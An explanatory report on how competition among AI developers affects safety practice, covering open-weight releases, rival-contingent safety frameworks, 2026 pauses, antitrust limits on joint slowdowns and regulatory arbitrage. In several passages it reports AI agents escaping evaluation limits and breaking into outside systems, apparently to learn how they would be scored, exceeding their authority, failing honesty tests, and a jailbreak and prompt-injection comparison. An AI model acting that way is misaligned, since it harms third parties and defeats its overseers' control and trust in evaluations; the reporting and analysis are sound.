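The index doesn't cover Moonshot, which shows how little attention a late entrant can attract even when its models are close to the frontier. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 included tests in which automated attackers tried to get harmful answers from the model. These tests measure whether a model refuses, which is useful for a company's own chatbot, but not how much help the model could give once someone has removed the refusals from an open-weight copy.

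Mistral introduced itself in September 2023 by posting a download link to its first model, Mistral 7B. It said the instruction-following version had no moderation mechanisms and asked outside developers to help build some. Few people would call a model of that size dangerous, but Mistral has since released much larger ones. In 2026 it still had no safety framework, despite having signed the Seoul pledge. Experts found its leaders the most dismissive of extreme risks.

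### Meta's improvement

Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's date of entry doesn't change, so it can't explain either move.

Meta's safety practices improved while it was trying to catch up. After Llama 4's disappointing launch in 2025, it hired new leaders for its AI work, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark with a long safety report. According to the report, the model without safeguards reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta added safeguards and judged that they reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It also kept the weights private, so users couldn't remove the safeguards.

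A laggard that wanted only to save time would not have done this, but Meta had reasons besides caution to change. Its research effort had billions of dollars in funding, new laws in Europe and California required more disclosure, and juries had begun to punish it for harm to children on its social networks. The experts still gave it only a D+, partly because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

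xAI may have fallen partly because it did not answer the institute's survey, which it had answered for every previous edition. But the experts also had new evidence of harm, including the sexualised images, and gave xAI a failing grade on current harms.

### Entrants founded on caution

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Anthropic says it had a working version of Claude in summer 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public the following March. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety framework of any major developer. OpenAI followed after three months, Google DeepMind after eight and Meta after seventeen.

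Anthropic is a counterexample to the claim that only risk-takers enter, since founders can also start a company because they are more worried about AI's risks than their old employer. Its delay in releasing a model in 2022 is especially informative because it had no product to advertise at the time. The delay ended within months of a rival's launch, as would be expected if competition pushes developers toward riskier practices. Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause, as have OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

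Safe Superintelligence went further by promising to build nothing but a safe superintelligence, free from short-term commercial pressure. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no product. An entrant can therefore stay out of the race to release models if its investors are patient. Staying out doesn't make a developer careful, however, and outsiders can't easily check Safe Superintelligence's practices because it has published little about its research and released no models for them to test.

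### Why followers give their models away

Most of the low-scoring entrants release open weights, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. A new company has few customers and little reputation. Programmers have a reason to try a free model, and they can run it on their own computers without sending data to a company they don't know. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* adds that customers can adapt open models to specialised work and run them more cheaply.

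An open release also costs a follower less than it would cost the leader. Suppose a developer could earn $100 million a year by selling access to its model. If it releases the weights, other companies can host the model, and the developer's earnings from access fall to $40 million. But if the free model also attracts cloud customers who add $80 million in profit, the developer is $20 million better off. A leader earning $20 billion from access would lose $12 billion if its earnings fell by the same 60%, and few companies could recover that much elsewhere.

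A free model can also hold down the price of a rival's product. If the free model is nearly as good as the leader's, the leader can't charge much more than it costs to run the free one. This suits a company that earns its money from something else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that Meta could release Llama openly because selling access to models was not its business.

A company can have these motives without being careless, but they become dangerous because an open release is permanent. A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can block the dangerous requests or switch the model off. Once people have copied the weights, they can keep using the flawed version even if the developer publishes a better one.

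Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics, told Tom's Hardware that removing an open model's refusals gives it no new abilities. Most of the danger therefore comes from the first open model to have a dangerous ability, since a second model with the same abilities adds little.

A precaution by the leading closed-model developer can stay effective only until open models catch up. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open models were just over four months behind closed ones in September 2026. That April, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software. At an average lag of four months, a comparable open model would have arrived by late summer. The wait may be longer, because the estimate covers general capability, and an open model can match the leader on most tasks but still be worse at breaking into computers.

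### Official tests of open-weight models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with American models in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions hidden in material they were reading.

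CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which wants the world to buy American AI, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign models. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but gaps this large are unlikely to come from small choices in the method. An outsider could also take control of the agents, which matters even to a careful customer who has no wish to misuse the model.

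A more basic difference between open and closed models is that a person who downloads an open model can leave out the protections around it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared two closed models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get around the second's. The improvement came from protections both in the model and around it.

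Developers can make open models harder to misuse by removing dangerous material before training. Researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the British institute tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering texts on biological threats out of the training data of small models. The filtering reduced general ability only a little, and 10,000 steps of later training on such texts did not restore the missing knowledge. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies in the request, and no one has shown that the method works as well on models near the frontier.

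OpenAI, an incumbent, postponed the release of its open-weight gpt-oss models twice in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests. It trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and released the weights after concluding that even those copies stayed below its "high" risk level. This is the relevant test for an open model because a malicious user could do the same training. The test is expensive, but companies that release open weights can already afford to train the models.

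### Would open publication slow the race?

Gan's model of racing labs provides an unexpected argument for openness. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and win the commercial prize by moving faster, so they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

Publishing research also changes how a lab weighs the danger it creates. Suppose three labs are racing. If they keep their research private, a lab that does more of it gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the added danger. If they share their research, the lab's extra work speeds up all three a little, and it gets only a third of the benefit too. It then has no reason to go faster than the three labs would choose together.

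| Three labs | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private race | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Private research, but speed no longer affects who wins | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Every finding public at once | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall far short of this ideal: developers publish after a delay, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from using what they publish. Some competition remains even when the delay is short. By Gan's figures, a lab that stays four months ahead of two equally matched rivals would have about a 40 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three were even.

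Gan's result is also hard to apply to DeepSeek or Mistral because it is about openness among leaders, who are the developers least likely to choose it. A follower's release doesn't reveal the leader's latest findings, so the leader keeps its advantage and may hurry to extend it. Gan's model covers only catastrophes caused by a lab losing control of its own AI, so it leaves out criminals who misuse published weights.

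### Models that broke into other organisations' systems

The most serious known incidents of 2026 involved leading developers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on an internal evaluation in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also reports that the models reached Australian and Canadian government computer systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the evaluation would score them.

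Anthropic disclosed a similar problem the same month. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the company had set up some evaluations wrongly, so its models attacked real organisations. The earliest cases dated to April.

The Future of Life Institute's experts mention a milder incident involving an entrant, Alibaba, in which one of its agents acted without permission. They credit the company with handling it properly.

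These incidents count against any simple claim that established or highly graded developers are safe. The index had just ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, but its experts had also warned that developers paid too little attention to the risks of models used inside the company, where the July attack began.

These incidents are much weaker evidence that leaders are less careful than entrants. A leader has more capable models, runs more agents and tests them harder, so it has more chances for something to go wrong. It may also be better at noticing problems and more willing to disclose them. Suppose a leader runs its agents 10 million times, one run in a million leads to a break-in, and the public hears about 80 percent of the break-ins. The public would know of eight, on average. If an entrant ran its agents 500,000 times over the same period, with four times the risk per run and a 25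 percent chance of disclosure, the public would know of an average of 0.5. The leader would have 16 times as many known break-ins, even though each of its runs was less likely to cause one.

The incidents therefore don't show whether entrants take less care than incumbents. Capability may predict this kind of accident better than care does, because a model that can't break into a protected system won't do so, however badly its developer supervises it. If so, entrants that catch up will face the same problem, and most of them have published less than incumbents about how they would detect it.

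### What else could explain the gap

Country explains much of the difference in grades between incumbents and entrants. All three incumbents are American, while four of the six entrants are Chinese or French. Among American companies alone, incumbents average 1.87 and entrants 1.66, a gap of 0.2 points instead of 0.9. The American entrants' average is almost meaningless, because it combines Anthropic, which has the top grade, with xAI, which is near the bottom.

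Chinese developers also work under different rules. They must file their algorithms with the government and pass security assessments before they launch a public service, but no binding national rule covers risks such as loss of control. American developers have relied more on voluntary promises, which are easier to find, so the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a guide to the Chinese rules. The guide can reduce the bias in the institute's index, but it can't reveal tests that a company shows only to officials.

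Money explains less of the difference between developers. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China, and xAI has raised tens of billions of dollars, but both scored below 1. Anthropic had far less money than Google when it published its framework. Writing a framework costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. Hiring biologists, hackers and outside testers costs more, so a lack of money may still explain some of the missing tests at smaller developers.

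Founders' views seem to matter, though what founders say about danger is an unreliable guide to what they do. Anthropic, whose founders left their employer over safety, and Mistral, whose leaders have played down extreme risks, are at opposite ends of the index. But Musk, who had warned about AI for years, registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking developers to pause.

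The better test of the entrant effect is whether the gap between entrants and incumbents widens as competition grows. Among the entrants, xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D− between the two editions of the index, while Alibaba and Anthropic kept the same grades. Among the incumbents, OpenAI fell slightly, Google DeepMind stayed level and Meta rose. The gap widened, which is consistent with the entrant effect. But the editions are only about six months apart, and in that time the institute added two indicators on harm and military use, a new expert joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the survey. Any of these changes could have affected the grades as much as the field's growth did.

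## How one developer's shortcuts change what the others do

An entrant that launches with weak safeguards may also change how incumbents behave. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI and warned that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up", which pushes every lab to speed up.

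If one developer released a model and managers at a second decided they now had more to lose by waiting, they would shorten a test or lower the score a model needs before launch. If nothing bad happened, they would keep the change for the next model, and a third developer would start to regard it as normal.

One developer's shortcuts don't necessarily lead others to cut their tests. Managers may ignore the rival, or they may save time by postponing other projects instead. Two firms may also cut their tests in the same month for unrelated reasons. The best evidence of influence is therefore a memo, meeting or policy in which a firm gives a rival's conduct as its reason for cutting tests.

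### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders gave staff about two weeks to prepare ChatGPT, using an older model, partly because they feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. The Atlantic later reported that the leaders had heard rumours of a chatbot that Anthropic was holding back.

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-documented case of a company lowering a standard because of a rival. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. The New York Times described company slides that showed Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a faster route through its reviews. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation group, told staff that products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but that 80 or 85 percent on fairness, instead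 of 99, might be enough for a launch.

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Before Bard's public launch in March, one employee who tried it called it a pathological liar, and another said its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

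Bloomberg also reported that Gennai had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai said she had corrected mistakes in their assessment and added risks they had missed. Google kept some caution by opening Bard as an experiment with a waiting list. There is no public evidence that anyone followed the diving advice.

Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot the day after Google announced Bard. Within ten days the chatbot had threatened users and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, to leave his wife for it. Microsoft found that long conversations confused the model and limited each one to five turns. Even so, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email the following month that it was a fatal error "to worry about things that can be fixed later".

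But Microsoft took one of its shortcuts before ChatGPT was released. In 2022 it tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. When a former OpenAI employee described this in 2024, Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it. A user had complained about the chatbot's rudeness a week before ChatGPT's release, so the release cannot explain why Microsoft skipped approval. Microsoft may have been responding to Google's dominance of search, a market in which it was far behind. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

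### Launch dates and shorter tests

Later reports of rushed testing mostly concern OpenAI. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Employees told The Washington Post that the safety team had about a week to finish its tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had wanted to launch before Google's event. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

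In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had been given six months to examine GPT-4 but were getting only days for newer models, with some given less than a week for o3. Eight people familiar with the process told the paper that competition was to blame. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

Nearly all these people were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. METR's account is more useful because it made a similar complaint under its own name. It said it had relatively little time to test o3 but did not say why.

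OpenAI attributed the shorter testing periods to automation. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, but had not abandoned tests led by people. A computer can finish in an afternoon some tests that would take experts weeks, but it is less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to test for. The GPT-4 tester said finding such a danger had taken two months. Testing periods fairly clearly became shorter, but it is less clear how much protection was lost or how much of the change was due to rivals.

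Late entrants can set off the same reaction. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman welcomed the new competitor and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Within a week, OpenAI launched deep research, and it published the system card late. Altman's statement is good evidence that DeepSeek made OpenAI hurry. But he never said deep research was one of the accelerated releases, so the late system card may be a coincidence.

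| Change | Rival's move | Evidence that the rival caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tests Bing without approval, 2022 | Google's lead in search | Weak, and ChatGPT came later |
| Google accepts a lower fairness score, winter 2022–23 | ChatGPT | Strong: company slides and a manager's remarks to staff |
| OpenAI tests GPT-4o in about a week, May 2024 | Google's conference | Moderate: anonymous employees |
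| OpenAI brings releases forward, January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Strong for speed, none for shorter tests |
| OpenAI gives testers less time with o3, April 2025 | Several competitors | Moderate: anonymous testers, while OpenAI credits automation |

Firms can also hurry without any known loss of care. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did well, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". He postponed other projects, including advertising, so that staff could improve ChatGPT.

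### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks explicitly allow a developer to take fewer precautions if its rivals do. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

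The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same help elsewhere, but how much less depends on whether they would go elsewhere. Suppose 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack. Of these, 70 use a rival's model that stops half of such requests, and 30 only ever use ChatGPT, which stops 95 percent. About 37 get help. If OpenAI loosens its filter to stop only 60 percent, the filter is still stricter than the rival's, but 47 criminals get help. OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change would raise that risk.

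The clause also lets one careless entrant affect much larger companies. The rival only has to be capable enough to count as high-risk, even if it is unsuccessful or little known. If its model has open weights and users can remove the safeguards, a larger company has to do very little to be more protective than the rival.

OpenAI promised to announce any use of the clause, and no such announcement is publicly known. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 version when it rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability as "Critical". In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

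Google DeepMind's condition was broader and vaguer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that its decision to adopt the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that its precautions might protect society only if all relevant organisations took them. The condition set no threshold and required no announcement, so outsiders would have had trouble telling whether the company had relied on it.

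Each major revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has made its exception easier to meet. The first version, in September 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The October 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, rivals can meet the condition just by catching up. Anthropic will delay dangerous models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

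Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to commit alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Both the policy and the company's explanation of it show that Anthropic was responding to rivals. The policy change also came during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Axios mentions the two together, but unless evidence of a link emerges, only their timing connects them.

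Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race themselves by resisting laws that would have bound all of them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. That weakness would remain even if OpenAI deleted the clause about rivals.

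There is no public sign that Anthropic has used its new exception to go ahead with a model it would otherwise have delayed, but the exception would usually be available. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and under the policy Anthropic decides whether a lead of that size is significant.

### The pauses of 2026

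If competition always won, a developer with close rivals would never choose to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026.

| Month | Developer | What it held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of training for deployment, and its largest planned training run | Its models' break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's hacking ability |
| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, and training of its most capable models | The model exceeded its authority in tests, and agents got around internet limits |
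| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model failed tests including one for honesty. The new monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But the pauses were short. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting its models off from the internet, and that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than two months after the company cancelled the earlier launch.

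Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, is a better test because, by the company's own account, no incident forced it. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company moved pretraining from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them.

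Anthropic's six-week training delay is almost as long as the median model has held the lead on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could lose first place for a while. But the delay is small compared with how much the company has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, work that once took 52 weeks takes 26, or 32 with the delay. Smaller research projects also continue, which recovers some of the lost time.

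Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot check the dates, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It still argues that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors.

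Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reports, though index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a major index. Managers who assume that any delay will frighten investors may overestimate the harm from waiting.

### Which promises other companies copied

Amodei argues that good practices can spread between companies as bad ones do, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the AI race.

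This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that some candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. But autumn 2026 provides a clear case of copying. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The essay also called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and then for a wider agreement that included China. Altman said OpenAI would use outside evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chairman, Demis Hassabis, backed the general direction, according to Business Standard.

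On 29 September, leading developers signed an accord at the White House that encouraged similar steps. NDTV Profit lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement. Evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but thezvi says developers are withholding some access to protect their intellectual property.

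The promises that spread required less sacrifice than a delay. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay on 30 November, OpenAI answered within hours by proposing limits on superintelligence that all labs would share, but it did not offer a matching delay. Anthropic had also begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones, and Amodei asked Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A typical lead lasts less than 60 days, which helps explain why he wants a law and has not adopted the longer wait alone. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

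No Chinese or European developer signed the accord. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

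By December there was little sign that entrants had gained from the pauses. In late November the three leading developers were the same as before, and no Chinese model was in Arena's top twenty. If anyone benefited, it was probably Google, an incumbent. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The effect of Anthropic's delay will not appear until the next generation of models comes out.

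A longer slowdown might not help followers much either, because they learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. For instance, they train on the answers of American models and reuse methods that American companies have shown to work. If American companies delayed releasing finished models by six more months, Chinese developers would also wait longer to learn from them. The argument is weaker for limits on research itself, which ChinaTalk expects would shrink the American lead.

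### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

A company can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, but an agreement among companies to slow down together may break it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, whatever their purpose, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead explains that a court could easily treat a joint pause as a restriction on output, a classic practice the act was meant to prevent.

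A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule banning members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger and said such arguments belonged in Congress. AI developers who say that competition makes them careless would be making nearly the same argument.

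Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots have already sued and want to represent other customers, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). According to *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies agreed on 12 September to slow their products' improvement. They compare this to price fixing because, they say, subscribers got less for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged intense competitive pressure.

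The plaintiffs need to show an agreement, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Executives who publicly praised an essay did not necessarily promise each other anything. But Amodei wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that companies should voluntarily work together to set standards while laws were being written, which the plaintiffs could cite as evidence. They may find it harder to show a slowdown, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and all three leading developers released new flagship models in November.

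Even a weak antitrust case can discourage developers from cooperating. Felstead notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, possibly because sharing unreleased ones would have attracted regulators. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" in his first essay. By November, lawyers were offering developers advice such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

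Felstead suggests several remedies. A 1984 law protects some joint research from the harshest antitrust treatment, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could extend that protection to temporary pauses made in response to a specific danger. It could also pass a law modeled on a 2015 one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Regulators could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or developers could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

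### The charge that it would be a cartel

Critics think the companies want protection from competition more than protection from AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down.

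A shared slowdown would help the leaders keep their positions. If all developers improved at half their previous speed, a follower that was catching up would take twice as long to do so, and the leader would have longer to sign up customers. But so far the companies do not look much like a cartel. Cartels normally raise prices or hold back products, while Anthropic cut its price with Fable 5.2 and rivals kept releasing competing models.

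A law could also protect incumbents without any secret agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. In remarks reported by Ya Libnan, he said large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but these requirements would not work for the many small, specialised models businesses use. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

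Lawmakers could remove most of this disadvantage by exempting small developers. But an exemption based on company size would also cover a small entrant whose open-weight model had dangerous abilities. If the entrant released that model without safeguards, the release could meet the first condition in OpenAI's clause.

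## Whether developers move to places with looser rules

A law can bind developers that would never sign a voluntary promise, but only if they can't avoid it by moving. Uber avoided California's permit for self-driving cars by sending its cars to Arizona. This is jurisdictional arbitrage, which means placing a company, data centre, test or product in one place to avoid a stricter rule in another. Close competition makes this more tempting, because a firm that escapes a slow or costly rule gains on those that follow it.

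### What a developer can move

An AI developer can register in one country, employ researchers in a second, rent chips in a third and sell to customers almost everywhere. Moving any one of these activities changes only some of the rules the developer must follow.

| What the developer moves | Rules it may leave behind | Rules that can still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Company law, taxes, some limits on investors | Sales rules in every market, and Chinese review of technology developed in China |
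| Staff | Employment law, including protection for whistleblowers | Controls on exporting know-how |
| Data centre | Local permits for power and pollution | American export rules on the chips inside |
| Training run | Limits on which chips the developer can buy at home | European copyright duties, if it sells the model in the EU |
| Testing | Local permits for tests in public places | Reporting duties wherever it sells the product |
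| Product launch | The rules of any market it skips | The rules of every market it enters |

Some rules apply to a company wherever it operates. BIS (2026), the American agency that controls exports, requires a licence before anyone supplies advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

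Other rules depend on where a developer's customers are. The EU AI Act covers every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is established. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* shows that the act also covers foreign AI systems when people use their output in the EU. A foreign developer needs an authorised representative in Europe, which the law firm Freshfields describes as a new role under the act. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

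A developer can't avoid Europe's rules by moving from Paris to Dubai, because they apply when it sells its model in Europe. It would have to give up its European customers, and the cost of that depends on how many it has. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer that makes $1 billion a year in profit from Europe will comply, while one that makes $10 million will leave or never enter. Entrants often have few customers in a strict market, so they lose less than incumbents by staying out.

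The act still has gaps. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A powerful model that its developer never releases may therefore fall outside the law, even though July's break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal evaluation. Officials would also struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no office or money in Europe, while anyone in Europe could still download its open-weight model.

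### Ships, banks, factories and FTX

Shipping is the standard example of jurisdictional arbitrage. A ship follows the law of the country where its owner registers it, and the owner can often choose a country with which it has no other connection. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's shipping capacity, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, although their citizens control very little of it. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. They also reduce owners' taxes and wage costs, so the figure shows how easily owners can choose another country's law, but not how much safety rules influenced their choice.

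Other countries responded by enforcing rules when ships came into port. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, an American-owned tanker flying a Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their harbours and detain dangerous ones. After the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, the United States began to require double hulls on tankers calling at its ports, whatever their flag, and an international rule followed in 1992.

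Banks also move money toward countries with looser rules. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked bank lending and investment from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007. These foreign claims grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year. Other things equal, they grew 2.25 to 2.61 percentage points faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most. Large banks from strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lenient ones.

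Loose rules alone did not attract much money. They attracted more where the law protected property and creditors. A one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' rights went with about 6 points more growth, which is more than the difference in growth between the most and least restrictive countries. Governments may also have changed their rules in response to the money, and Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out but could not.

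Moving to places with looser rules isn't always harmful. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015) examined 916 cross-border bank takeovers and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than those of the banks they bought. A buyer used to strict supervision may improve the bank it takes over. Karolyi later wrote that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern.

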